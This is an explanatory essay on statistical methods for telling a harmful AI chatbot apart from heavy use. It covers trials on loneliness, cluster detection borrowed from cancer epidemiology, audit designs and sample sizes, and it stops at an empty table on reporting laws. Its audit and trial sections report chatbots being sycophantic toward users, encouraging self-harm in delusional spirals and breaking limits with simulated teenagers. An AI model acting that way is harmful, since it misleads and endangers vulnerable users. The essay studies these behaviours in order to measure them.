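Because the researchers largely fixed the length and number of conversations, the result is close to a comparison at equal hours. It is reassuring about using a warm chatbot for a few minutes a day, but it can't rule out harm from using one for three hours a night. The increased desire for companionship suggests that some people would use the chatbot more if they could choose.

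Another 1,506 people had one conversation with the chatbot and answered questions a month later. Their odds of saying goodbye to it at the end were half those of people who had used it for a month. Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random and don't treat the difference as causal, though it might show that attachment grows with use.

A smaller trial had a better comparison group for measuring the effect of using a companion at all. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial could easily have missed a small effect because it had so few people,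 but it is evidence against the idea that companions are always unusually addictive.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took chatbots away from people who already used them. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI assistant web addresses.

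The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day break (p = 0.028). An effect of this size would make a person of median loneliness less lonely than about 54% of people. Those who took the longer break also had more in-person contact with others. There was no clear effect on mood or general wellbeing.

This is a total effect of access to AI, with no adjustment for hours, so it is closer to a comparison per user than per hour. If harm rose in proportion to use, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but the effect on loneliness was no larger for people who had spent more time on AI each day. However, participants estimated their own daily time before the trial, and errors in those estimates could hide a link with hours. The effect was larger for people with older accounts. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness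 had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, although there was no clear difference in ChatGPT use between the groups among the 326 people who shared their logs. Recent hours therefore don't seem to explain the whole effect.

The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. More of the two-week group finished (86%, compared with 74% of the one-day group), possibly because they could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the others. Reweighting the data to allow for dropouts gave similar results. Of those who finished the two-week break, 81% complied fully. The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, who may have been the people most attached to it.

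None of these trials was designed to measure self-harm or other kinds of harm recorded in incident databases. A slight change in average loneliness may be weak evidence about those harms.

### Who is leading whom?

When heavy users of a companion app do badly, its developer can argue that vulnerable people sought it out. OpenAI's researchers have made a more cautious version of this argument. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and found that a small group had increasingly emotional conversations. They could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in those people's lives had caused the change. In their trial with MIT, people who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations.

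Critics blame chatbots' design for heavy use. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits, filed after the deaths of young users, that arose from concerns that chatbots put continued engagement ahead of safety. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary, argues that flattery from chatbots may make people less able to correct their own mistakes and may keep them coming back. If so, a company that asks for its harm reports to be divided by hours of use would get a lower harm rate because of hours its own design created.

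Long-term surveys support parts of both arguments. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who scored lower on a broad measure of social connection later used chatbots more for company, but using chatbots more did not clearly predict lower scores later. On a single question about emotional isolation, greater use did predict greater loneliness later. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

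Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no direct link with their wellbeing a year later, after adjusting for their earlier wellbeing and later use. But people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive users at the second survey had lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link.

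The researchers take this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. But they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern. Adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier can't rule this out.

Dropout also limits the findings, because the people who used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers. They still argue that developers should stop treating engagement as a main goal, because time spent on an app can look like success even if it replaces time with friends.

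AI companions may also help some people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that talking to a companion eased loneliness. This doesn't contradict the evidence on heavy use, because the same app could comfort someone in the short term but leave them with fewer friends over time.

Both sides could be right about the same person. A lonely user may open the app more, see friends less, become lonelier and use it even more. Last week's loneliness then confounds the effect of this week's hours, but it is also partly a result of earlier hours. If researchers adjust for it, the estimate misses some of the harm done by earlier use. If they don't, the estimate mixes the effect of loneliness with the effect of the app. Smit and colleagues note that questions like this usually require *G-methods*, a family of techniques for exposures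 that change over time. One of them weights users so that past loneliness no longer predicts hours, without holding loneliness fixed. It requires regular measurements of loneliness and hours, and it fails if something unmeasured affects both.

An analyst who has only total hours and reports can still calculate what different explanations would imply. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long on companion chatbots as on professional ones such as ChatGPT. If the hazard per hour were the same for both, the rate ratio would be 1 per hour and 4 per user. Switching to a companion would then quadruple a user's risk if design caused all the extra time, and leave it unchanged if users' own preferences did. If design increased time by 42%, as the engaging voice did compared with text in the trial, switching would raise the risk by 42%, and the rest of the fourfold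 difference would come from differences between the users. The 42% figure could easily be too low for a commercial companion app, because the trial lasted only four weeks and most participants did little more than the required five minutes a day.

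## When is a cluster of reports more than chance?

Even with accurate hours and the right adjustments, a harm rate can be high by chance, especially if it is based on few reports. Suppose a database sorts harm reports into 40 deployment contexts with equal hours of use and equal risk, so that each should get about two reports a year, but one, a companion app, gets seven. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a town seems to have too many cancer cases. We can apply their methods to harm reports, but AI data violate several of their assumptions.

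### Observed and expected cases

For the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Foster, Lavery and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns*, explain how health departments can compare the cases they observe with the number they would expect. They use indirect standardisation, the method behind Waymo's crash benchmark, and apply the cancer rates of a reference population, usually the whole state, to each age group. The example in the guidelines is an invented county:

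| Age | People | State rate per 1,000 | Expected cases | Observed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 20,000 | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 50–59 | 23,000 | 7 | 161 | 150 |
| 60–69 | 25,000 | 10 | 250 | 200 |
| 70 and over | 15,000 | 15 | 225 | 250 |
| All | 83,000 | | 656 | 650 |

Dividing observed by expected cases gives the *standardised incidence ratio*, here 650 ÷ 656 = 0.99. An approximate 95% interval is:

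(√observed ± 0.98)² ÷ expected

For the county as a whole, the interval for the ratio of observed to expected cases runs from 0.92 to 1.07. It includes 1, so there is no sign of an excess overall. But people in their forties had 2.5 times as many cases as expected, with an interval from 1.9 to 3.2. A shortfall among people in their sixties hides this excess in the county total.

The companion app's ratio is 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5, with an interval from 1.4 to 6.6. Taken alone, that looks like a real excess.

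The result depends on the reference population. Foster and colleagues advise choosing one that is similar in traits such as age and income but differs in the suspected exposure. Comparing a companion app only with other companion apps would hide any harm they all cause.

### When health departments stop

US health departments hear about more than 1,000 suspected cancer clusters a year and can't study them all. CDC's *Decision Making Form for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* lists ten questions to help them choose which to investigate. Six are about the cases, including whether there are more than expected, whether the difference is statistically significant and whether the cases are concentrated in a few years or one area. The other four are about possible environmental causes.

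If all ten answers are no, the department stops, explains its findings to the person who raised the concern, and keeps monitoring the area routinely. If there are more cases than expected and the answer to at least one of the other five questions about the cases is yes, it investigates further. If the answer to an environmental question is yes, it takes that evidence into account or involves another agency.

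When numbers are large, about half of all ordinary places will have slightly more cases than expected. If that excess is the only "yes" on the form, the rules don't specify whether the department should stop or go on.

CDC's 2013 guidelines, which the current ones replaced, gave numerical examples. A ratio below 2, with either fewer than ten cases or an interval that included 1, might justify closing an inquiry if there was also little evidence of an environmental cause. A ratio above 4, with an interval that excluded 1 and at least ten cases that might share a cause, was a reason to continue. The companion app falls between these examples, where the guidelines said the decision was hardest.

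Foster and colleagues warn against judging a cluster by statistical significance alone. Investigators may never find the cause of even a significant excess. In Fallon, Nevada, significantly more children had leukaemia than expected, but one of the largest cluster investigations CDC had taken part in found no significant link with any environmental contaminant.

### One context in forty

If a context expects two reports and each report arises independently, the Poisson distribution gives a 0.45% chance of seven or more. That is the right figure for someone who chose this companion app before looking at the data. Someone who looked through all 40 contexts and picked out the worst needs the chance that at least one of them would get seven or more:

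1 − (1 − 0.0045)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.17

A database of 40 equally safe contexts would therefore contain a "cluster" like this one about one year in six. If the expected number were instead two reports per context per month, and the analyst looked for a bad month anywhere in the year, there would be 480 chances to find one. The probability that at least one context would have a month with seven or more reports would be about 89%.

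An analyst can correct for searching 40 contexts by flagging only those with at least eight reports, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But this makes real problems harder to detect. An app that caused three times as much harm as the others would average six reports and would reach eight only about a quarter of the time. With four times as many hours of use in every context, the threshold would be 19 reports, and the app would reach it about 87% of the time.

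### Drawing the boundary afterwards

The correction works only if the analyst knows how many comparisons there were. Often nobody knows, because people notice a cluster first and define it later. Epidemiologists call this the Texas sharpshooter problem, after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. An analyst who reads a year of harm reports might notice seven about teenagers who used role-play features late at night, and treat that combination as a context. The analyst would have done the same with seven reports about divorced men who used voice mode.

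*Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster* (Coory, Wills and Barnett, 2009) shows how much a cluster's significance can depend on the assumed number of comparisons. In the Illawarra region of Australia, 12 people near an industrial plant that released benzene had leukaemia, when about 3.5 cases were expected (p = 0.00056). The formula above raises the p-value to 0.028, which is still significant, if the comparison is with about 50 Australian cities that have a factory producing benzene, and to 0.30 if it is with all 647 local government areas.

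Ten women at a broadcaster's studios in Brisbane had breast cancer when 1.6 cases were expected. The investigators adjusted for 40,000 possible groups of 150 Australian women, which raised the p-value from 0.000014 to 0.44. Adjusting for 1,000 groups would have raised it to only 0.014. Coory and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons can only be a subjective guess. The investigators found no cause but were still concerned, and management evacuated the site.

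The analyst can avoid the guess by using new data, writing down the boundary first and then counting only harms that happen later. If the companion app gets seven or more reports again the next year, the 0.45% applies without adjustment, because there was only one comparison. For AI, though, publicity about the first cluster could cause the extra reports.

### The scan statistic

When an analyst can list every boundary worth considering in advance, a computer can search them all and correct for the search. The statistician Martin Kulldorff developed the *spatial scan statistic* to do this. The method places circles of many sizes all over a map and compares the observed and expected cases inside each circle with those outside it (Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff, 2010, *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*).

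*Clusters of Adolescent and Young Adult Thyroid Cancer in Florida Counties* gives the formula for the comparison. If n is the number of cases inside the circle, E the expected number and N the total on the map, the likelihood ratio for a circle with more cases than expected is:

(n ÷ E)ⁿ × ((N − n) ÷ (N − E))ᴺ⁻ⁿ

This is how many times more probable the data are if the circle has its own rate than if one rate applies everywhere. Now treat each of the 40 contexts as a circle and suppose that they have 80 reports in total. For the companion app:

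(7 ÷ 2)⁷ × (73 ÷ 78)⁷³ ≈ 51

The scan statistic is the largest of these ratios, usually expressed as a logarithm. One ratio has to be the largest even when there is no real cluster, so the test needs an estimate of how large it tends to be by chance. To get one, a computer randomly assigns the 80 reports to contexts in proportion to their expected numbers, records the largest ratio, and repeats the process until it has 999 simulated results. If the real result ranks r-th from the top among all 1,000 results, the p-value is r ÷ 1,000.

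In about 150 of the 999 random datasets, the busiest context would have seven or more reports. The real data would therefore rank about 151st, and the p-value would be about 0.15. This is slightly lower than the earlier 17% because the total is fixed at 80.

The simulation corrects only for boundaries that the computer searched. ATSDR's *Spatial Cluster Detection Tutorial using SaTScan* (2025), a training module from a US public-health agency, explains that the standard software lets a circle contain up to half the population. Users often lower this limit to between 10% and 25% to get more meaningful clusters. An analyst who tried several limits and reported only the most striking result would bring back the original problem. The contexts in which people use AI have no natural map, so someone has to decide beforehand which products may form a group.

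The method is useful for checking an alarm. In *Evaluating cluster alarms*, researchers used a version that searches both places and periods to examine an apparent excess of brain cancer in Los Alamos, New Mexico. They found that the excess was not statistically significant after adjusting for the many places and periods searched.

### Lucia de Berk and the Toronto babies

In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison for four murders and three attempted murders. The following year an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempts. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) reports that her ward at a children's hospital in The Hague had eight suspicious incidents in 1,029 shifts, all eight while she was on duty. The criminologist Henk Elffers told the first court that the probability of her being present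 at so many incidents by chance was 1 in 342 million.

Elffers got 1 in 342 million by multiplying three p-values, one for the children's ward and two for wards where she had worked earlier. A product of p-values is not itself a p-value. A nurse who worked on 20 wards and had an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 on each would get a product of about 1 in a million. A standard formula for combining three independent p-values gives about 1 in 1.6 million instead of 1 in 342 million.

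The other problems were in the data and the model. The children's ward was a poor place to test the suspicion because the suspicion had begun there. The larger of the other two wards was a somewhat fairer test. De Berk worked about a sixth of the shifts there and was present at about a third of the 14 incidents. Chance alone would produce a share that high roughly 7% of the time. Statisticians challenged the model, the biased data and the multiplication, and *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* puts the overall probability at perhaps as much as 1 in 25.

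The appeal judges wrote that they had used no calculation of probability in reaching their verdict. Gill and colleagues argue that the raw counts had still influenced the judges and many of the medical experts. In 2010 a court acquitted de Berk after new evidence undermined the claim that she had poisoned one of the children. The judges who acquitted her said that medical errors had shortened patients' lives.

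Deaths on her ward may really have increased. The hospital had begun moving babies with genetic defects from intensive care to the ward so that they could go home sooner. A test for chance can't distinguish that change from the arrival of a dangerous nurse.

Investigators in Toronto also suspected a nurse after a cluster of baby deaths. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* mentions a later proposal that latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have caused the deaths. When deaths rose on a newborn ward in England, a statistician worked out the date of the increase, and a doctor recognised it as the day the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula. Similarly, reports about a companion app might jump on the day another company updates the language model the app uses.

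### What a small p-value leaves out

In 1988 prosecutors in Maryland accused the nurse Jane Bolding of murdering patients in intensive care. Patients had suffered 57 cardiac arrests while she was their main nurse, and no more than five under any other nurse in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures showed only that she was present, not that she had committed a crime.

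A p-value is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if only chance is at work. People easily mistake it for the probability that only chance is at work, given the data. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The two probabilities can be very different. Most people who grew up in Peru speak Spanish, for example, but most Spanish speakers did not grow up in Peru.

Bayes' rule gives the probability people actually want. In *An Italian CSI drama* (2022), Gill gives it in the form of odds:

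posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds before seeing the data, and the likelihood ratio compares two explanations, as in the scan statistic. Suppose one nurse in five million murders patients, and a cluster of deaths is a million times more probable with a murderer than without one. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 5, or a 17% probability of murder.

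The same calculation works for the companion app. Suppose that 1 in 20 contexts is three times as harmful as the rest, so its expected number of reports is six instead of two. Exactly seven reports are 40 times as likely when the expected number is six as when it is two. This raises the odds that the app is one of the more harmful contexts from 1:19 to about 2:1, which still leaves a 32% chance that it is no worse than the others, despite the p-value of 0.0045. If only 1 in 200 contexts is that harmful, that chance rises to 83%.

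Publicity can also produce a cluster. Suppose 5% of contexts are three times as harmful, 10% are ordinary but have had a famous lawsuit that tripled reporting, and 85% are ordinary in both respects. Seven reports are equally likely whether harm or reporting has tripled. Given seven reports, the probability is 29% that the app is more harmful, 58% that publicity raised reporting, and 12% that the cluster arose by chance. The analyst can largely dismiss chance and still think the app is probably no more dangerous than the rest.

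Coory and colleagues suggest using Bayes' rule for cancer clusters as well, because it forces experts to state their prior beliefs. For Illawarra, where investigators had all but ruled out a common cause, they consider a sceptical prior reasonable. Theirs has the same effect as having already seen 23 cases where 23 were expected. Adding the new data gives:

(23 + 12) ÷ (23 + 3.5) ≈ 1.3

The estimated ratio falls from 3.4 to 1.3, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.84. Readers who disagree can see which assumption to dispute.

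### Reports that arrive in bunches

Tests for clusters depend heavily on their assumptions, as the review *Cancer Cluster Investigations* points out. The calculations so far make four assumptions that AI harm reports violate. They assume that reports arise independently, that harms are equally likely to be reported everywhere, that contexts don't overlap and that the analyst knows how much use each context gets.

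One incident can lead to many reports, and the AI Incident Database has averaged about five per incident. If every incident led to five reports, a context with two expected reports would have only 0.4 expected incidents, and two incidents would be enough to reach seven reports. The chance of that is 6.2%, compared with 0.45% if reports were independent. Counting incidents instead of reports solves this part of the problem, but incidents aren't independent either. One family's lawsuit may encourage others to come forward about separate deaths.

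Publicity also raises the number of reports that an analyst should expect. If press interest doubles reporting for the companion app, the expected number is four, and the chance of seven or more is 11%. The expected number should also be higher if the analyst's data leave out some hours of use. Cancer researchers can get a county's population from the census, but analysts have no comparable count of app use.

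Overlap can also lower the chance of finding a cluster. Many people use both a general assistant and a companion app, and one news story may attribute harm to both. If the 40 contexts were 20 pairs that always shared their reports, the chance of finding a cluster somewhere would be 9% instead of 17%. A cluster in one member of a pair would also appear in the other and seem to confirm it. A simulation can account for this overlap by moving each event together with all its labels.

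Statisticians call it *overdispersion* when counts vary more than independent random events would. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. The *negative binomial model* adds a term:

variance = mean + mean² ÷ k

This distribution can arise when each context has its own underlying rate. The smaller k is, the more these rates differ, and when k is very large, the model is nearly the same as Poisson. With a mean of 2 and a k of 2, the variance is 4 and the underlying rates typically differ from their average by about 70%.

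| Model, with two reports expected per context | Chance of seven or more in one context | Chance in at least one of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reports (Poisson) | 0.45% | 17% |
| Rates differ between contexts (negative binomial, k = 2) | 3.5% | 76% |
| Each event leads to five reports | 6.2% | 92% |

Ordinary differences between nurses matter in the same way. Gill comments that Elffers's approach in the de Berk case showed only that nurses differ.

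The negative binomial model also gives wider intervals than the Poisson model in a regression. With 60 reports for a companion app and 10 for a homework tool at equal rates per hour, the Poisson interval for the rate ratio ran from about 0.5 to just under 2. The negative binomial interval with k = 2, for comparing companion apps in general with homework tools in general, runs from about 0.13 to 8. The analyst would need more products of each kind to narrow it substantially, because more reports about the same two products would barely narrow it.

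But the extra variation may come from the harm the analyst is trying to detect. If five of the 40 contexts are dangerous, their high counts lower the estimate of k, which makes each of the five look less unusual. A context can therefore fall within the model's normal range even if its product harms people.

### Shipman's patients

The case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, shows the danger of dismissing a cluster. Other doctors noticed that an unusual number of his patients were dying, but a police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. Police later learned that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives, altered their medical records and benefited from suspicious changes to wills. A court convicted him in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and investigators suspected that he had killed as many as 250.

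The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues argued afterwards that routine monitoring of death rates would have raised the alarm years earlier. One way to monitor a rate is to add up the evidence as it arrives. Suppose that a new app should get two reports a month and the analyst wants to know if its true rate is double that. Each month's score is:

reports × log(2) − 2

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between four expected reports and two. The analyst keeps a running total and raises an alarm when it passes 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000. If the rate is double the normal rate, the total grows by about 0.77 a month on average and reaches the threshold after roughly nine months. If the rate is normal, the total tends to fall, and its chance of ever passing the threshold is at most 1 in 1,000. Across 40 contexts, the chance of any false alarm is at most 4%, however long the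 monitoring lasts.

Testing every day at the usual 5% level would produce a false alarm about once every 20 days, as Abrams and colleagues point out. The running total avoids this, but it still works only if the reports are independent and the expected number is correct.

Greater vigilance also makes false accusations more likely. Gill and colleagues describe a "Shipman effect" after the public inquiry criticised health administrators for not noticing Shipman's murders sooner. They believe it contributed to the conviction of Ben Geen, a nurse in Banbury, England, who received a life sentence for two murders and 15 counts of grievous bodily harm. The case was not purely statistical, because Geen had a syringe that had held a muscle relaxant when police arrested him. But the hospital team that compiled the list of suspicious collapses had access to about 4,000 patient records and looked only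 at what had happened on Geen's shifts, so it could not tell how often patients collapsed when he was away.

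## Studies that could separate a harmful product from heavy use

Even if seven reports about a companion app are too many to be due to chance, more reports of the same kind can't show whether the cause is the app, its users' distress or publicity. Other kinds of study can, but each relies on an assumption that could be wrong.

### Sampling hours instead of adding them up

A *case-control study* compares cases with a sample from the population that produced them. Here the cases are harm reports, each linked to an hour of use, and the controls are hours picked at random from all use of both products. If the sample contains a fraction f of all hours, then:

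odds ratio = (app reports ÷ assistant reports) ÷ ((f × app hours) ÷ (f × assistant hours))

The f cancels, which leaves the rate ratio, so the analyst never needs the total hours.

The method works within strata too. Take the equally safe companion app and general assistant whose report rates differed 6.2-fold because of distress. One in 10,000 of their 210 million hours makes 21,000 control hours:

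| | App reports | Assistant reports | App control hours | Assistant control hours | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 80 | 80 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 6 | 196 | 600 | 19,600 | 1 |
| All | 86 | 276 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 6.2 |

The false difference disappears within each stratum, and researchers have to label only 21,000 hours for distress instead of 210 million. The estimate is only slightly less precise as a result. For hours in distress, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.71 to 1.40, compared with 0.73 to 1.36 if every hour had a label.

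The design assumes that every hour has the same chance of selection. If the app's maker sampled one hour in 5,000 and the assistant's maker one in 10,000, every odds ratio would be half what it should be. Companies that keep their total hours secret may also refuse to take part, because anyone who knows f can calculate the total. Researchers could instead recruit a panel and ask its members at random moments which chatbot they are using, if any. The panel would have to resemble the products' users, and people in a crisis are probably less likely to answer.

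Better controls don't correct reporting bias in the cases. A safer design would take cases from a source that records them whether or not anyone blames a chatbot, such as all hospital admissions for self-harm in a region, and ask the patients for permission to check which chatbots, if any, they had been using.

### Comparing people with themselves

*Self-controlled* designs compare periods when a person used a product with periods when the same person did not. Imagine 100 people who each harmed themselves once in a year and each used a companion app for three months of it. If 40 of the harms fell in the app months and 60 in the other nine, the rate ratio is:

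(40 ÷ 3) ÷ (60 ÷ 9) = 2

A difficult childhood or a long-term illness raises a person's risk in both periods, so its effect cancels out of the ratio. People who never came to harm don't affect the ratio, so researchers need records only for those who did.

Comparing each person's months with and without the app does not correct for a crisis that prompts them to install it. Suppose the app is harmless and everyone uses it for three months of a year. Each person installs it at the start of a one-month crisis, when their risk is ten times its usual level. The three app months carry 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 units of risk, and the other nine months carry 9. The rate ratio is (12 ÷ 3) ÷ (9 ÷ 9) = 4, so the harmless app appears to quadruple the risk.

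Researchers can check whether harm was already rising in the weeks before people installed the app, but this would miss a crisis that began the day they installed it. Gaps in use that users didn't choose, such as server outages, provide more convincing evidence. The trial that made people give up AI assistants for two weeks created such a gap deliberately. But outages are short, and suddenly losing an AI companion may itself distress someone who is attached to it.

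Harm can also change later use. If parents delete the app after a suicide attempt, the harm is counted against fewer months of use than the person would otherwise have had, which inflates the ratio. A *case-crossover study* avoids this problem by examining only use before the harm, for example by comparing use on the day before with use on earlier days.

### Reading a random sample of conversations

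Auditors can also sample conversations at random and count the bad ones by a fixed rule. This count doesn't depend on how likely people are to notice or report a problem.

The largest such audit so far is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's view of reality or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

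Severe potential to distort reality was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. A product used only for relationship advice could therefore have more than eight times the rate of one used only for coding, even if both ran on the same model.

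The results also suggest that complaints are a poor guide to this kind of harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

A conversation with the potential for harm may not lead to any. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions users regretted in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may not return to the chat to say so. They also rated each transcript alone, which would miss dependence that built up over months. The 0.076% figure for "severe" distortion of reality includes fabricated information, so it is not a rate of confirmed delusions.

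The ratings may not be accurate enough for something this rare. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that measure counts a moderate case rated severe as agreement. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a similar method. It took a random sample of 1 million conversations, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 requests for personal advice. Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of these and in 25% of those about relationships. Keeping one conversation per user gives someone who chats once as much weight as someone who chats every night. If heavy users get worse answers, this method will give a lower rate than counting every conversation would. An audit meant to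 estimate the rate per hour should take a random sample of hours of use.

Anthropic links the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pushback. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. But the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9) to the rate of sycophancy. Most of the gap must have another cause, unless pushback has a far stronger effect in relationship conversations.

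Samples chosen because something went wrong can't give a harm rate for ordinary use. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases after users expressed suicidal thoughts, but these conversations were with people in delusional spirals.

### Giving every chatbot the same users

Testing chatbots with the same simulated users removes differences in the mix of use. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with the same 30 simulated people, running each pairing three times, for 810 conversations. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University, covers 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and substance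 misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in more than 80% of the chatbots. That result applies to chatbots without a system prompt saying that the user might be a teenager.

Both studies accessed the models through developer interfaces, so they didn't test the memory, notifications and characters that a companion app adds. The 810 conversations also lasted at most ten turns, too few to catch many of the failures that appear in long conversations.

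Small tests also miss rare failures. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) raises this problem in its evaluation of the mental health chatbot Ash on 20,000 real conversations. If auditors find no failures in 810 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 270. If they find none in 20,000, it could be as high as about 1 in 6,700.

Simulated users can show how often each chatbot fails in a given kind of conversation, and random samples of real use show how common that kind of conversation is.

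Comparing two products in an audit requires assuming that the classifier makes the same errors on both. Suppose 0.1% of conversations on each product are harmful, and the classifier flags all of them. It also wrongly flags another 0.1% of conversations on a companion app, because it mistakes a fictional villain's threats for real ones. It wrongly flags only 0.01% on an assistant, because people rarely use the assistant for role-play. The measured rates are then 0.20% for the app and 0.11% for the assistant, so the app appears 1.8 times as harmful even though the true rates are equal.

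In a spring 2026 pilot run by Anthropic (2026), three research groups ran their own questions on Claude usage data but saw only the combined answers, not the conversations. They first tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. Auditors could measure these errors separately for each product by asking a few hundred of its users for permission to read their conversations.

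### Releasing changes in a random order

A company can learn more by controlling who gets a feature. It could switch on the evening messages discussed earlier for a random half of its users and count harms per user in each half, including people who stop using the app. The two halves would have the same mix of people. If families and reporters don't know who has the feature, harms in both halves would also be equally likely to be reported.

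The existing randomised trials of chatbots are far too small to separate a harmful product from heavy use. At 104 harms per million users a year, the rate in the evening messages example, about one harm would occur every four years in a trial of 2,500 people.

It would be wrong to give people a feature to see whether they harm themselves, but companies release features and safeguards gradually anyway, and they could randomise the order. Say that harm reports per million users rise from 100 to 150 in countries that get a feature in March, and from 80 to 96 in countries still waiting. Rates rise by half in the first group and by a fifth in the second, so the feature's estimated effect is a 25% increase (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

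This assumes that without the feature, reports would have risen by the same proportion in both groups. A famous lawsuit in one early country would violate this assumption. The number of countries also limits how statistically significant the result can be, however many users they have. With three early countries and three late ones, there are only 20 ways to choose the early group, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 10%. With four of each, the lowest possible p-value is about 3%.

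The effect of a new model is hard to isolate unless users receive it in random order. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose in the conversations users had given feedback on, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. The new models may have caused the rise, or different people may have started giving feedback. Anthropic could have told these explanations apart by keeping a random tenth of users on the old model for a month.

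Researchers could randomise people between competing apps, for instance by offering volunteers a free subscription to one or the other. No company can run this kind of trial on its own app and a competitor's.

### How many reports a comparison needs

A fair comparison still needs enough harms. Analysts usually want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, in a two-sided test at the 5% level. For two products with equal exposure, the expected number of reports for the safer one has to be about:

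(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1 ÷ R) ÷ (log R)²

R is the true rate ratio, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. If one product's rate is double the other's, this gives 7.84 × 1.5 ÷ 0.48 = 24.5, so the study needs roughly 25 reports for the safer product and 49 for the other.

| True rate ratio | Reports, safer product | Reports, riskier product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 26 |
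| 2 | 25 | 49 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 119 |
| 1.2 | 430 | 520 |

These figures assume that reports are independent. If every incident led to five reports, the study would need five times as many reports. The number needed also depends on how use is split between the products. If the companion app had twice the assistant's rate of reports and a twentieth of its hours, detecting the difference would take about 18 reports for the app and 180 for the assistant.

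Public databases contain far too few self-harm reports to reach these numbers. The AI Incident Database had six matching cases about individual people in 2025, across all chatbots. At that rate, collecting 74 reports would take about 12 years, even if every report concerned one of the two products.

Audits produce results much faster because they count more common events. At a rate of 0.076%, about 33,000 conversations from each product would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. The experiment with evening messages would need roughly 240,000 users in each group for a year, which a large company could easily manage.

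### What reporting laws require

As of December 2026, none of the main AI incident reporting laws in the EU, California and New York requires hours of use or numbers of users alongside incidents:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
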